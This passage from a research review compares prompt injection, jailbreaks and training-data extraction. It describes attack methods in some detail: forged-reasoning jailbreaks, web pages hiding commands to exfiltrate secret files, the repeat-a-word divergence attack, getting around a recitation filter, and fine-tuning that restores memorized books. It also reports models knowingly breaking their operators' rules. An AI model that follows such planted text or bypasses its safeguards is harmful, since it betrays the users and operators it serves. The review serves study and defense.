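The argument separates extraction from injection more firmly than from jailbreaks. A base model will often give harmful answers too, as Qi and colleagues found. The dangerous knowledge and the memorized novel both entered the weights in pretraining, before any safeguard existed. The only reason we don't call these harmful answers jailbreaks is that a jailbreak, by definition, has to overcome a refusal. Extraction doesn't have to overcome one, and the novelist can object whether or not the developer told the model to keep the book private. So part of the contrast comes from defining jailbreaks by the safeguard they defeat and extraction by the text it exposes.

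Jailbreaks and training data extraction still differ in what the model must have stored. A jailbroken model can piece together a dangerous recipe from many sources and explain it in its own words, and it may do this better as its general understanding improves. Extraction requires the model to reproduce exact text, and its success depends heavily on how often that text appeared in training. A developer could therefore reduce verbatim memorization substantially while leaving the model's knowledge of chemistry almost intact.

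Defenders of a common cause can reasonably reply that few people attack base models. Most use finished assistants, which may have learned to refuse to recite long copyrighted passages or private details. The employee who wants the novel then succeeds only if the text is in the weights and the assistant will release it. Memorization explains only the first condition. The second might involve the same failure of trained refusal as the poisonous gas recipe, so attacks with separate origins could still end in the same failure. As this reply would predict, NIST notes that many jailbreak techniques also work for extracting information.

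Researchers could test this reply by comparing two assistants that have memorized the same book equally well but differ in how easily people can jailbreak them. If extraction and jailbreaks share a last step, the book should be harder to extract from the assistant that resists jailbreaks better. If the book is equally easy to extract from both, then extraction depends on the memorized text and has little to do with the safeguard.

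## Do models misjudge who is speaking, or know and obey anyway?

When the office assistant forwards files because a stranger's email told it to, the model may have processed the command as if the employee had typed it. Or its internal states may have registered that the command came from someone else, and it obeyed anyway. The assistant's behavior can't show which happened, because it forwards the files in both cases. The difference matters because misjudging the speaker could also explain some jailbreaks, while obeying despite a correct judgment would need another explanation.

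### Reading roles from internal states

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Ye and colleagues measured which role a model assigns to each token. Their instrument is a probe, a simple formula applied to the list of numbers *h* that the model computes for a token at one of its layers. The probe's score for a role *r* is

P(*r*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / (the sum of the same expression over all roles)

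Training sets the weights *w* and *b*. The roles are system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its reply, and their scores add up to 100%.

If such a probe were trained on real conversations, it could get every answer right by learning style alone, because text with the user label always sounds like a user, and likewise for the other roles. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each role's labels. The words were identical in all the versions, so the probe could only learn how the labels affected the model's internal states.

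They then tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the average reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies. When they deleted all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%, even though the probe had learned only from labels and so should have failed. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user labels, and the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

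Text that sounds like reasoning evidently has much the same effect inside the model as text labelled as reasoning, and style has more effect than the label when the two conflict. This pattern held across four open models and 200 conversations. Text in a user's style, placed under tool labels as in an indirect injection, still scored 76% to 88% as user text. The labels had some effect, raising the tool score from about 5% or less to between 9% and 20%.

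Position was the dominant cue for the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input scored high as system text regardless of its label, while a correctly labeled system prompt that began at the 100th token scored about 5%.

### Forged reasoning and planted commands

To see whether attackers can exploit this, Ye and colleagues designed a jailbreak that adds to a harmful request a forged passage imitating the target model's reasoning and concluding that answering is allowed. A model's reply is supposed to follow from its reasoning, so a model that mistakes the forgery for its own reasoning should act on it without further checks. They tested the jailbreak with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models from 2025. Ordinary attempts succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average, and between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 models.

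The second setting was an indirect injection. An agent had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b (26%). Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

The forgeries probably didn't work because their arguments were persuasive, since absurd arguments, such as a rule that depended on the color of the user's shirt, worked nearly as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers had a language model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style, average success fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries' average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%. The original forgeries had scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%. Replacing only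 the phrase "The user", a common opening in this model's reasoning, cut success from 61% to 42%.

The researchers then tested whether the scores predict which attacks work. They grouped 626 jailbreak attempts by reasoning score, half using the original forgeries and half the rewritten ones. The success rate was 9% in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. For injections, they put one fixed command into 212 different frames, some of them just statements that the text came from the user, and made 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b. The success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest user scores to 70% where it had the highest.

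### Which steps are causal

In the style experiment, changing the style while keeping the argument lowered both the internal score and the success rate. That doesn't prove that the lower score caused the drop in success, because style could affect each of them separately. For example, an excuse in ordinary prose may look more like the jailbreaks that models have learned to refuse.

The rise from 9% to 90% adds less evidence than it seems to, because the original forgeries had much higher scores than the rewritten ones and also succeeded far more often. Combining the two groups would produce a steep curve even if the score did not predict success within either group.

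The injection result is better evidence, because the command never changed. Ye and colleagues also checked whether the user score merely reflected the role stated in the text around the command. With that role held constant, the score still predicted whether the attack succeeded (logistic regression coefficient 6.01). A rise of ten percentage points in the score went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high (e^0.601). This is still a correlation, because the researchers changed the text around the command and did not directly change the model's internal state. A direct test would keep the text fixed, shift the internal state from "user" toward "tool", and check whether the attack fails.

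Misidentifying the speaker also isn't enough to make an attack work. gpt-oss-120b read user-style text under tool labels as 85% user, almost the same as gpt-oss-20b's 88%, yet the plain hidden command hardly ever worked on it. Ye and colleagues think models like this resist because they recognize familiar attacks, and would fail on unfamiliar ones. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent in the middle of a task may instead ignore a command simply because it is unrelated to the task. Resistance is therefore weak evidence that a model identifies the speaker correctly.

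The probes covered four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and both prediction curves come from the smallest. A further test gave that model 160 conflicts between system and user instructions. Predicting which instruction the model would follow from the ratio of system score to user score gave a result of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Using the number of tokens alone gave 0.59. Role readings therefore help predict the outcome of ordinary conflicts too, but leave much of it unexplained.

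### Signs of an injection in models that obey it

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, that a model's internal states can reveal an injection even while the model obeys it. They ran eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, as agents on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. They used probes to estimate, from each model's internal state just before it responded, whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On unfamiliar attacks, tasks and system prompts, the best probe for each model ranked a random infected case above a random clean one 93% to 98% of the time. On two models, the researchers also had a language model rewrite injections until they hijacked the agent, and the probes detected these at least as well.

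Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. To close it, they inserted a short passage of cautious reasoning at the start of the model's response whenever the probe raised an alarm. On a hard set of attacks, the success rate fell from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 44.0% to 7.0% for gpt-oss-20b. Inserting the passage at every turn, with no probe, worked about as well. The models could evidently tell an injection from the user's task when prompted to think about it, but this doesn't show that they had already done so unprompted.

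It is also uncertain what these probes detect. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) used only text lengths and position in the conversation, with no access to a model, and scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard kind of evaluation. Dong and colleagues' scores are in the same range. Dong and colleagues also tested on unfamiliar tasks, but an injection may make a tool result longer there too.

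Kale and Vishwanath then trained probes on harder comparisons, such as the same conversation with the injection removed. These probes flagged 4–27% of injection-free conversations, down from 41–80%, and still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had worked on the agent. So the probes do seem to detect a real signal beyond the shortcuts, at least in applications included in their training. In new applications, how well they worked depended on the model.

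Even if the signal is real, the model may not have registered a lack of authority. Dong and colleagues gave each model paired statements to find which belief best tracked the probe's output. For two of the Qwen models, it was the belief that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. This fits role confusion quite well, since a probe could pick up the oddity of a command that reads like the user's words in the middle of a tool result. The two teams also measured at different places, one at the injected words and the other at the point where the response begins. For gpt-oss-20b, which both teams studied, the best match was the belief that a tool result appeared to contain malicious instructions. That is harder to explain as a simple mistake about who is speaking, although the match was only moderate.

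How well probes detect injections also doesn't explain why some models resist them better than others. Across the whole AgentDojo test, attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 0.4% on GLM-5.2, though probes detected injections well in both. In the most resistant models, the beliefs that best matched the probe were about whether injected instructions were influencing the planned response. These models may connect the signal that an injection is present to their next action, but a pattern across eight models is weak evidence for this.

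### Changing the outcome from inside

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) told five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to act as a company's customer service agent and answer only questions about its products. They then had users try to override that instruction. Whenever an attack succeeded, they reran it and replaced the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt with the average state from attacks that had failed.

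In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the replacement rarely changed anything in the first half of the model. At layer 24, it turned about 90% of the successful attacks into refusals. To rule out differences between prompts, the researchers also tested prompts that worked only some of the time. The replacement raised the chance of resistance on these from 57% to 93%, whereas random changes of the same size lowered it to 15%. In the other models, the most effective layer was also in the later part of the network.

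A simple classifier could distinguish attacks from harmless questions at the first layer, but the signal there was mostly about spelling. When the researchers disguised attacks by swapping letters for similar-looking digits, a detector at the first layer caught only 13.3% of them, while one at layer 24 caught them all. The first-layer signal is therefore far from a judgment that someone is exceeding their authority, and it doesn't show that the model recognizes an attack early and acts on it only later.

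The size of the effect depended heavily on the attacks. On two public collections with more varied wording, the replacement worked only about 12% of the time. The effect was also much weaker in models that reason before replying. Changing a single token's state did not control agents working over many steps, where injection does the most damage.

### Missing a rule, misranking it, or breaking it knowingly

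Kariyappa and Suh divide instruction-following into finding the relevant instructions, ranking them and complying, and they used models' written reasoning to find which stage failed. They put a rule in the system prompt and a conflicting request in the last user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. For each number of exchanges, 541 examples involved rules such as letter case or required words, and 1,860 involved attempts to extract protected text or gain access. When a response broke the higher-ranking rule, they used another language model to identify the first failed stage from the reasoning.

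When nothing separated the two instructions, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures on formatting rules came from ranking the instructions wrongly. As the distance between them grew, it increasingly missed the system's rule altogether. Gemma-4-31B shifted the same way but failed much less often. On protected text, Gemma rarely failed, Qwen mostly ranked the instructions wrongly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reasoned correctly and then broke the rule in its reply.

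Role confusion belongs mainly to the second stage, which includes attributing an instruction to the wrong source. It can't easily explain the effect of distance. These models process text from left to right, so adding exchanges after the system prompt doesn't change the internal states of its tokens. If the model represented the rule as system text with no exchanges between it and the request, it still did so with eight. The added text must have affected how the model retrieved the rule or processed the later request.

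In a smaller test, the system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated it from the request, and this fell to zero with eight exchanges. Regardless of the number of exchanges, Gemma was almost always right when the researchers asked it whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction. But that question, like Dong and colleagues' inserted reasoning, prompts the model to look for a conflict, so Gemma may not have noticed one while writing its French answer.

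Stronger evidence of knowing and obeying comes from a test with adaptive attacks. A second run of the same model checked each input for conflicts. If it found one, the software added a warning and restarted the model's response. The warning prevented many violations, but in nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, the check had found a conflict, so the model broke the rule despite an explicit warning.

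The failure to respect authority looks like at least two problems, getting the rank of an instruction wrong and not acting on the right rank. A single root could still explain all three stages if a model's internal sense of rank is weak, fades with distance and is overridden by a vivid request. That could be true of Qwen, whose failures moved from one stage to another as the conversation grew. It fits Claude less well, because Claude had already stated the rule and ranked it correctly in its reasoning. If there are two problems, a developer could make role labels much more prominent inside a model and fix only the first. The evidence from Claude calls for caution, because written reasoning can differ from the computation that produces the reply. Kariyappa and Suh treat it as fallible evidence for that reason, and outside researchers can't check Claude with role probes because its weights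 aren't public.

System prompt extraction may involve yet another weakness. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, studied attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They added an instruction to keep the system prompt secret, then measured

attention to that instruction / (attention to that instruction + attention to the attacker's question)

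In three small open models, this ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, often from the first token of the reply. This is a correlation, and attention doesn't measure perceived authority. The attacks often looked like ordinary questions, and a user who asks for the hidden instructions isn't impersonating anyone. A detector built for prompt injection caught only 38.3% of the attacks.

### Jailbreaks with no false speaker

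Most of the jailbreaks described so far, including disguised requests and fictional stories, don't depend on a mistake about the speaker either. For these, researchers have looked inside models for the refusal itself. As *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" in 13 open chat models in 2024. They computed it from a model's internal states:

*r* = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

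Adding the refusal direction *r* to a model's internal state made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of a state *h* that lies along it, which leaves *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r* if *r* has length 1. With the direction removed, the model answered harmful requests and kept its general abilities. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts similarly make the internal state match the refusal direction less closely.

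That suggested a simple account in which every jailbreak weakens one signal, but later work has complicated it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to refuse through several independent directions, and found that jailbreaks weakened five of these directions by 10% to 58%. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that write the start of the model's reply for it. The best single direction predicted refusal with a score of only 0.727, and the paper concludes that refusal is spread across many directions. The direction also varies between models that share a data recipe. Chang and colleagues examined twelve such models, and even at the best layer and token position, the refusal direction passed the standard checks in only five.

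Jailbroken models can also represent the harm in a request and answer it anyway. *HARC* (2026) compared three attacks, which used a persona, automatically refined wording and a request disguised as program code. All three suppressed the internal signals of harm and refusal while the model read the prompt. With the first two, both signals came back strongly during the reply, but too late to change its course. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to continue a harmful reply once they have started it. With the code attack, the signals were moderate and resembled neither those of a harmless reply nor those of an openly harmful one.

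This resembles Dong and colleagues' gap between knowledge and action, since in both cases the relevant information is present and the model still does the wrong thing. But the jailbroken model's states indicate harmful content, while the injected agent's indicate a foreign instruction. A stronger harm signal therefore wouldn't stop an injected request that looks harmless.

### Both attacks inside one model

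Few studies have measured both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections inside the same model. Ye and colleagues come closest. In gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning scored 79% as reasoning when it arrived in a user's message and 84% when it arrived in a web page. The web page's command to send the file also scored 51% as user text. The same kind of misreading accompanied both the harmful answers and the file theft, which is the best evidence so far that a jailbreak and an indirect injection can share a mechanism. However, the researchers designed that jailbreak to exploit role confusion, so its success doesn't indicate how many other jailbreaks work this way.

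Wen and colleagues tested whether the internal state that stops one kind of attack also stops others. They took the average state from direct attacks that had failed and inserted it into Qwen3-4B during attacks that used role-play or split the instruction across sentences. This stopped 96.5% of them, compared with 42.1% for an average state from harmless questions. The direct-attack state also stopped 95.5% of 44 successful indirect injections in a pilot. But in a larger set of indirect injections, an average state computed from that set did no better than a random change.

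The pilot result is promising evidence for a common explanation of direct and indirect injection. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks that seek dangerous information, because the pilot's attacks mostly tried to draw a customer service agent away from its assigned role. A less interesting explanation is that a state taken from refusals makes the model refuse, whatever is wrong with the request. The same method could then stop two attacks that succeed for different reasons.

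Different kinds of refusal seem to share some parts. Gemma-2-9B normally refuses requests for its system prompt by calling the information confidential. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) added one component of the refusal direction to the model's internal state, and the model then refused the same request by calling it harmful. This links the wording of two kinds of refusal, but it doesn't show that the attacks that overcome them work the same way.

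*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) modified models to suppress attention to text from an untrusted source, whatever the text says. When the researchers put jailbreak prompts in the untrusted channel, harmful answers fell to zero in all three models tested (from 41% in Mistral-7B), without any training on jailbreaks. A jailbreak that arrives in an email can therefore be stopped as an injection. If the employee typed the same words, this mechanism would not suppress them, because they would come through a channel that the model is supposed to obey.

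None of these experiments included training data extraction. Role probes would have little to measure in the usual extraction test, which involves no roles.

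## Does extracting training data require breaking a safeguard?

A model recites a novel only if its weights contain the text and nothing stops the model from outputting it. On this account, extraction can share a cause with jailbreaks only through the second condition, because a jailbreak works by defeating something that restrains the model. So it matters what normally keeps a model from outputting memorized text, and whether that is a safeguard.

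Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls memorization a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs. Memorization doesn't guarantee extraction, even without safeguards. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, computed how likely Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, was to continue passages from books exactly, and compared the results with those for a similar book it couldn't have seen in training. In some cases, a probability of little more than 10⁻²⁷ for the next 50 tokens was still too high to be explained by general knowledge of English. The model had memorized such passages, but an attacker would need roughly 10²⁷ attempts to extract one. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard worked.

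### Divergence in ChatGPT

The first good evidence that an assistant can withhold text it has memorized came from ChatGPT. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted various models with short random snippets and searched the outputs for runs of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web. Such runs made up 0.85% of the output tokens from a version of GPT-3.5 not built for conversation, but only 0.02% of those from the conversational version behind ChatGPT. Post-training therefore seemed to have almost solved the problem.

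The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It often did so a few hundred times and then switched to unrelated text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. In this state it output memorized text 150 times as often as in normal use, and three times as often as the model they used in place of its unreleased base model. By spending $200 on queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorized passages, including one person's email signature and contact details.

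The researchers then tested ChatGPT on text it had certainly memorized. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, while the less conversational version completed 75% of the same passages. Both models evidently had much of the same text in their weights but differed in how readily they output it.

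That difference wasn't necessarily due to a safeguard. Nasr and colleagues describe two obstacles to extracting training data from a chat model. The first is that its developer may have trained it to decline certain requests, and only this obstacle resembles what a jailbreak defeats. The second is the format of a conversation. A chat model always starts a new reply after the marker for the assistant's turn, so a user can't simply have it continue from the middle of a sentence. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the opening of an encyclopedia entry about the BBC and asked it to continue, it apologized and said they hadn't provided complete information about the number of staff. An assistant might well reply like this even without a rule against reciting its training data.

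The attack no longer works. It didn't work on any other commercial model the researchers tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

### Why repetition derails a model

Nasr and colleagues suspected that the repeated word acted like the end of a document. In pretraining, developers join many documents with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found a similar mechanism in several open models.

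It involves the attention sink, the tendency of language models to pay far more attention to the first token of an input than its meaning seems to justify. This appears to help models write fluently, but it requires a way to detect which token came first. In Llama 2, attention heads in the first layer favor tokens other than the one they are processing. The first token has nothing before it, so the heads can attend only to that token, which leaves a distinctive mark on its internal state. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to that state, and these values attract attention in later layers.

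A long run of one word produces the same mark. The heads have mostly copies of the same token to attend to, so the result is almost the same as for a token on its own. The neurons then respond to each repeated word as they would to the first word of a text. When Yona and colleagues switched these neurons off, the large values shrank for both the true first token and the repeated ones. The effect appeared after about 450 repetitions in a Llama 1 model and about 4,000 in a Llama 3 model.

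An informal version of their theorem explains what happens to the instructions at the start. Let *S*ₙ be an input with *k* fixed tokens followed by *n* copies of a token *x*, and let *S*\* be an input with only a single *x*. As *n* grows without limit, the model's internal state at the end of *S*ₙ approaches its state at the end of *S*\*. The reason is that a token's attention to everything before it has to add up to one. If the model attended equally to every token, the fixed opening would receive a share of

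*k* / (*k* + *n*)

If a model spread its attention equally over 20 opening tokens and 1,000 copies of a repeated token, the opening would get about 2%. Real models don't spread their attention equally, but they can favor any token only so strongly, so the opening's share still falls toward zero as the copies increase. The opening contains the user's instruction and the markers that show this is a conversation, so both lose their influence.

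Yona and colleagues also devised a targeted patch that records the neuron's value at the second token, where no sink should form, and imposes that value on every later token. In their examples, this stopped the divergence. On five standard tests of three models, scores changed by −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points, which the researchers call negligible, though one model did slightly worse on all five. They also found that certain groups of different words could trigger the same neurons, so a filter that only blocked repeated words would not fix the underlying fault.

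This explains the divergence better than it explains the leak. A model that processes its input as the start of a new text could write anything, and the researchers say they don't know how attention sinks lead to the release of training data. Their main example of a possible leak, a description of 3D printing, only paraphrases a web page from the training data, and a model could produce such a paraphrase from general knowledge.

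### Uncertainty before a memorized passage

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a sign that separates leaks from other kinds of divergence. They measured the model's uncertainty about each next token by its entropy:

*H* = − sum over every token *v* of *p*(*v*) × log *p*(*v*)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain what comes next and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Ko and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a set of 500 prompts asking it to repeat a token, and it diverged on 78% of them. Entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens before the model output memorized text. Any rise before meaningless text was usually smaller or shorter. They conclude that sustained uncertainty seems to be necessary for this kind of leak but doesn't guarantee one.

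"Necessary" is a strong word here, because only one of 500 repetition prompts in the paper's main comparison made this model output a passage from its training data. The better evidence comes from creating the uncertainty deliberately. The researchers used a gradient search, like the one Geiping and colleagues used for other attacks, to find short strings that kept the model as uncertain as possible about each next token. They then counted how many of 500 such strings led to at least 50 tokens of verbatim training text.

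| Base model | Random Wikipedia snippets | Random tokens | Tokens chosen to maximize uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 7.0% | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.6% | 10.8% | 22.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.4% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

The search roughly doubled the rate in the two larger models. It also provides evidence that was missing for the view that all three attacks are adversarial inputs. Geiping and colleagues had to know a text before they could search for a string that produced it, but Ko and colleagues did not need to know the output in advance. An attacker can therefore search for extraction prompts much as they would for jailbreaks. However, these were base models, so they had no safeguards to defeat.

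Inducing uncertainty was much less effective on a model with post-training. On the chat version of Llama 2 70B, the optimized strings extracted verbatim text 1.2% of the time, no more often than random tokens did. The rate rose to 3.0% only after the researchers further trained the model on questions paired with the wrong answers. Random tokens reached 2.4% after the same training, so most of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the uncertain state.

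### A fault in the architecture, or a lapse by the assistant?

Marks and colleagues interpret ChatGPT's divergence as a breakdown of its Assistant persona. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yona and colleagues found the same fault in base models, which have no such persona. The persona theory also gives no reason to expect divergence to depend so much on how a model splits words into tokens. Nasr and colleagues found that after about 250 copies of a one-token word, the chance that the less conversational version of GPT-3.5 would write another copy fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, the chance stayed above 99% even after several thousand copies.

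The fault could still make the model stop acting as an assistant, as a second step. Once the markers of a conversation lose their influence, less is keeping a chat model in that role, and it goes back to continuing text as it did in pretraining. Claude did something similar when it received a request for a poem without the usual markers and continued it as a programmer's file. A return to pretraining behavior would explain why ChatGPT's output after diverging looked so much like ordinary text from the internet.

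ChatGPT leaked three times as often as the stand-in for its base model. A return to the base model's behavior wouldn't explain that difference, though the two models also received different prompts, which could account for some of it. The experiments with uncertainty suggest that the confused state may itself favor memorized text. So divergence probably involves an architectural fault that then displaces the assistant. Most jailbreaks only need to displace the assistant. A fictional story or a request disguised as code doesn't depend on the model losing track of the first token, so there is no obvious reason why the patch would help against either.

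### One novel and four assistants

An attacker can get a book out of an assistant without confusing it. Ahmed and colleagues ran something close to a natural experiment with the first *Harry Potter* novel, which was in all four of the commercial models they tested, but with different obstacles to extracting it. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that were nearly exact and in the right order.

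| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost after the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The model that produced the most text had at first refused to produce any, so a refusal is weak evidence of how much of a book is in the weights. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is weak evidence too, because the model stopped at the end of the first chapter. Its refusals were inconsistent, and a request it had refused could work after a delay. When the researchers tried again with the first sentence of each chapter, they could extract memorized text that the original attempt had missed.

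Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the models' safety, because they tuned the settings for each model separately to get as much text as they could. Claude's replies had to stay under 250 tokens because longer ones could trigger refusals, while extraction from Gemini worked best with replies of up to 2,000 tokens and penalties for repetition.

Extraction that needs no jailbreak can still require getting around a safeguard. After a number of turns, Gemini began returning empty replies with a link to Google's documentation on blocking the recitation of copyrighted material. The researchers reduced these interruptions by changing the settings and the wording of their requests. They were working around a filter outside the model, although the model itself never refused. Grok, by contrast, recited most of *Harry Potter* without triggering any safeguard, though it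 refused partway through *1984*.

Comparing books within one model shows the first factor more clearly, because the settings and jailbreak method stay the same. Claude produced more than 94% of four books and at least 32% of three others. Across all models, most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Getting past a refusal doesn't help much if the model hasn't memorized the text well. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote new prose about the same characters and events, none of which counted as extraction. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

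In December 2025, the method still worked on some of the four systems. Their developers have since released newer models, and we can't assume the percentages apply to those, because both the training data and the safeguards may have changed. Even in July 2026, Cooper and colleagues got their results from older open models, whose probabilities anyone can compute.

### Fine-tuning that brings memorized text back

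Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Some AI companies sell it to customers who want a model for a particular job. It offers another way to separate the two factors, because it can change what a model releases without training the model on the text researchers hope to extract.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn a detailed plot summary into a passage in the author's style. In one experiment, every training example came from books by Haruki Murakami. The researchers then gave the models summaries of passages from 51 books by 32 other authors. The replies included long verbatim passages from those books. The longest passage from any of the three fine-tuned models was more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 words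 in a row.

The most informative results come from Llama 3.1 405B, because its developer released both the base model and the assistant. The researchers measured the share of a book's words that were in matching runs of at least five words, pooled over 100 replies to each summary.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of the book's words matched |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| Assistant | 10.5% to 24.5% |
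| Assistant after fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The base model's output included a 2,680-word passage. Post-training suppressed nearly all of this recall, and fine-tuning on a different author brought most of it back. The pattern also held for two French novels, even though the fine-tuning examples were in English. Since the fine-tuning didn't include the tested books, the assistant must have kept much of their text even when it wasn't producing it.

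### How much text really came back

The percentages overstate how much the models memorized because they count matches as short as five words. Cooper points out that researchers normally require about 37 words, because a capable model will often produce five consecutive words of a novel by chance. The summaries make such matches more likely by supplying names, events and sometimes exact phrases in the right order. Liu and colleagues removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can still reassemble a sentence from words scattered through the prompt. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measured coverage was 20% to 51% of the book, although no single reply contained a matching run of more than 20 words.

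The problem persists with somewhat longer matches. Cooper and colleagues tested a base model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia entries from before and after its training data ended. When they asked for the next 10 tokens, it produced an exact match for the new entries about 24% as often as for the old ones, though it could not have memorized the new ones. Liu and colleagues compared their results with chance matches to unrelated books, but Cooper wants a stricter control that runs the entire procedure on books published after the models' training.

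Breaking the matches down by length helps show how much was genuine extraction. In the experiments on other authors' books, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. On average, 48.5% of a book matched, so the long runs made up roughly 3% of a typical book. A few books were far more exposed. In GPT-4o's replies, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Cooper accepts that the long passages are real extraction and that fine-tuning can release memorized text. The dispute is about how much text was extracted, and whether scattered pieces could replace a book that costs less to buy than to extract.

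### What the synthetic stories rule out

The fine-tuned models might have recited books only because they had learned to expand summaries. To test this, Liu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with other texts and measured recall of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but computer-generated stories had much less effect. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data, and the generated stories probably weren't, so the researchers conclude that the fine-tuning text has to overlap with the pretraining data. If they are right, fine-tuning on books a model saw in pretraining restores its ability to recite other books it saw then.

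The contrast is real but less clear-cut than that. As Cooper notes, the generated stories still raised GPT-4o's score from 6.3% to 19.4%, though its longest verbatim run stayed at 18 words. With the same stories, Gemini produced a run of 64 words and DeepSeek one of 90, long enough to count as extraction. Woolf's novels also differ from the stories in literary quality, not only in being part of pretraining, and practice at writing accomplished literary prose like hers might bring any model's wording closer to Atwood's. The control shows that learning the task isn't enough to explain the results, but it doesn't establish that overlap with pretraining is the cause.

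### The parallel with fine-tuning that removes refusals

Fine-tuning can undo refusals too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples broke a model's safety training, and even harmless examples could weaken it. Both cases fit the view that post-training covers up older abilities without erasing them, because a comparatively small amount of further training brings back something the base model could already do.

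The fine-tuning results don't show that one safeguard blocked both the harmful answers and the novels. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so it could damage two separate behaviors at once. Its success also doesn't show which internal change mattered. To find a shared cause, researchers would need to locate the change that restores recall and check whether reversing it also restores refusals.

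The effect of different fine-tuning texts gives some reason to doubt a shared cause. If harmless examples weaken refusals, and refusals were what prevented the books from being extracted, then fine-tuning on the computer-generated stories should have increased extraction of *The Handmaid's Tale* more than it did. Ko and colleagues saw something similar in the chat version of Llama 2. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions with their correct answers did not increase exact extraction, which was 1.2% before and 0.7% afterward, while fine-tuning on the mismatched answers did. The argument is incomplete without measuring how often these fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests. But recall seems to depend on what a model is fine-tuned to do, and not only on whether fine-tuning disturbs its safety training.

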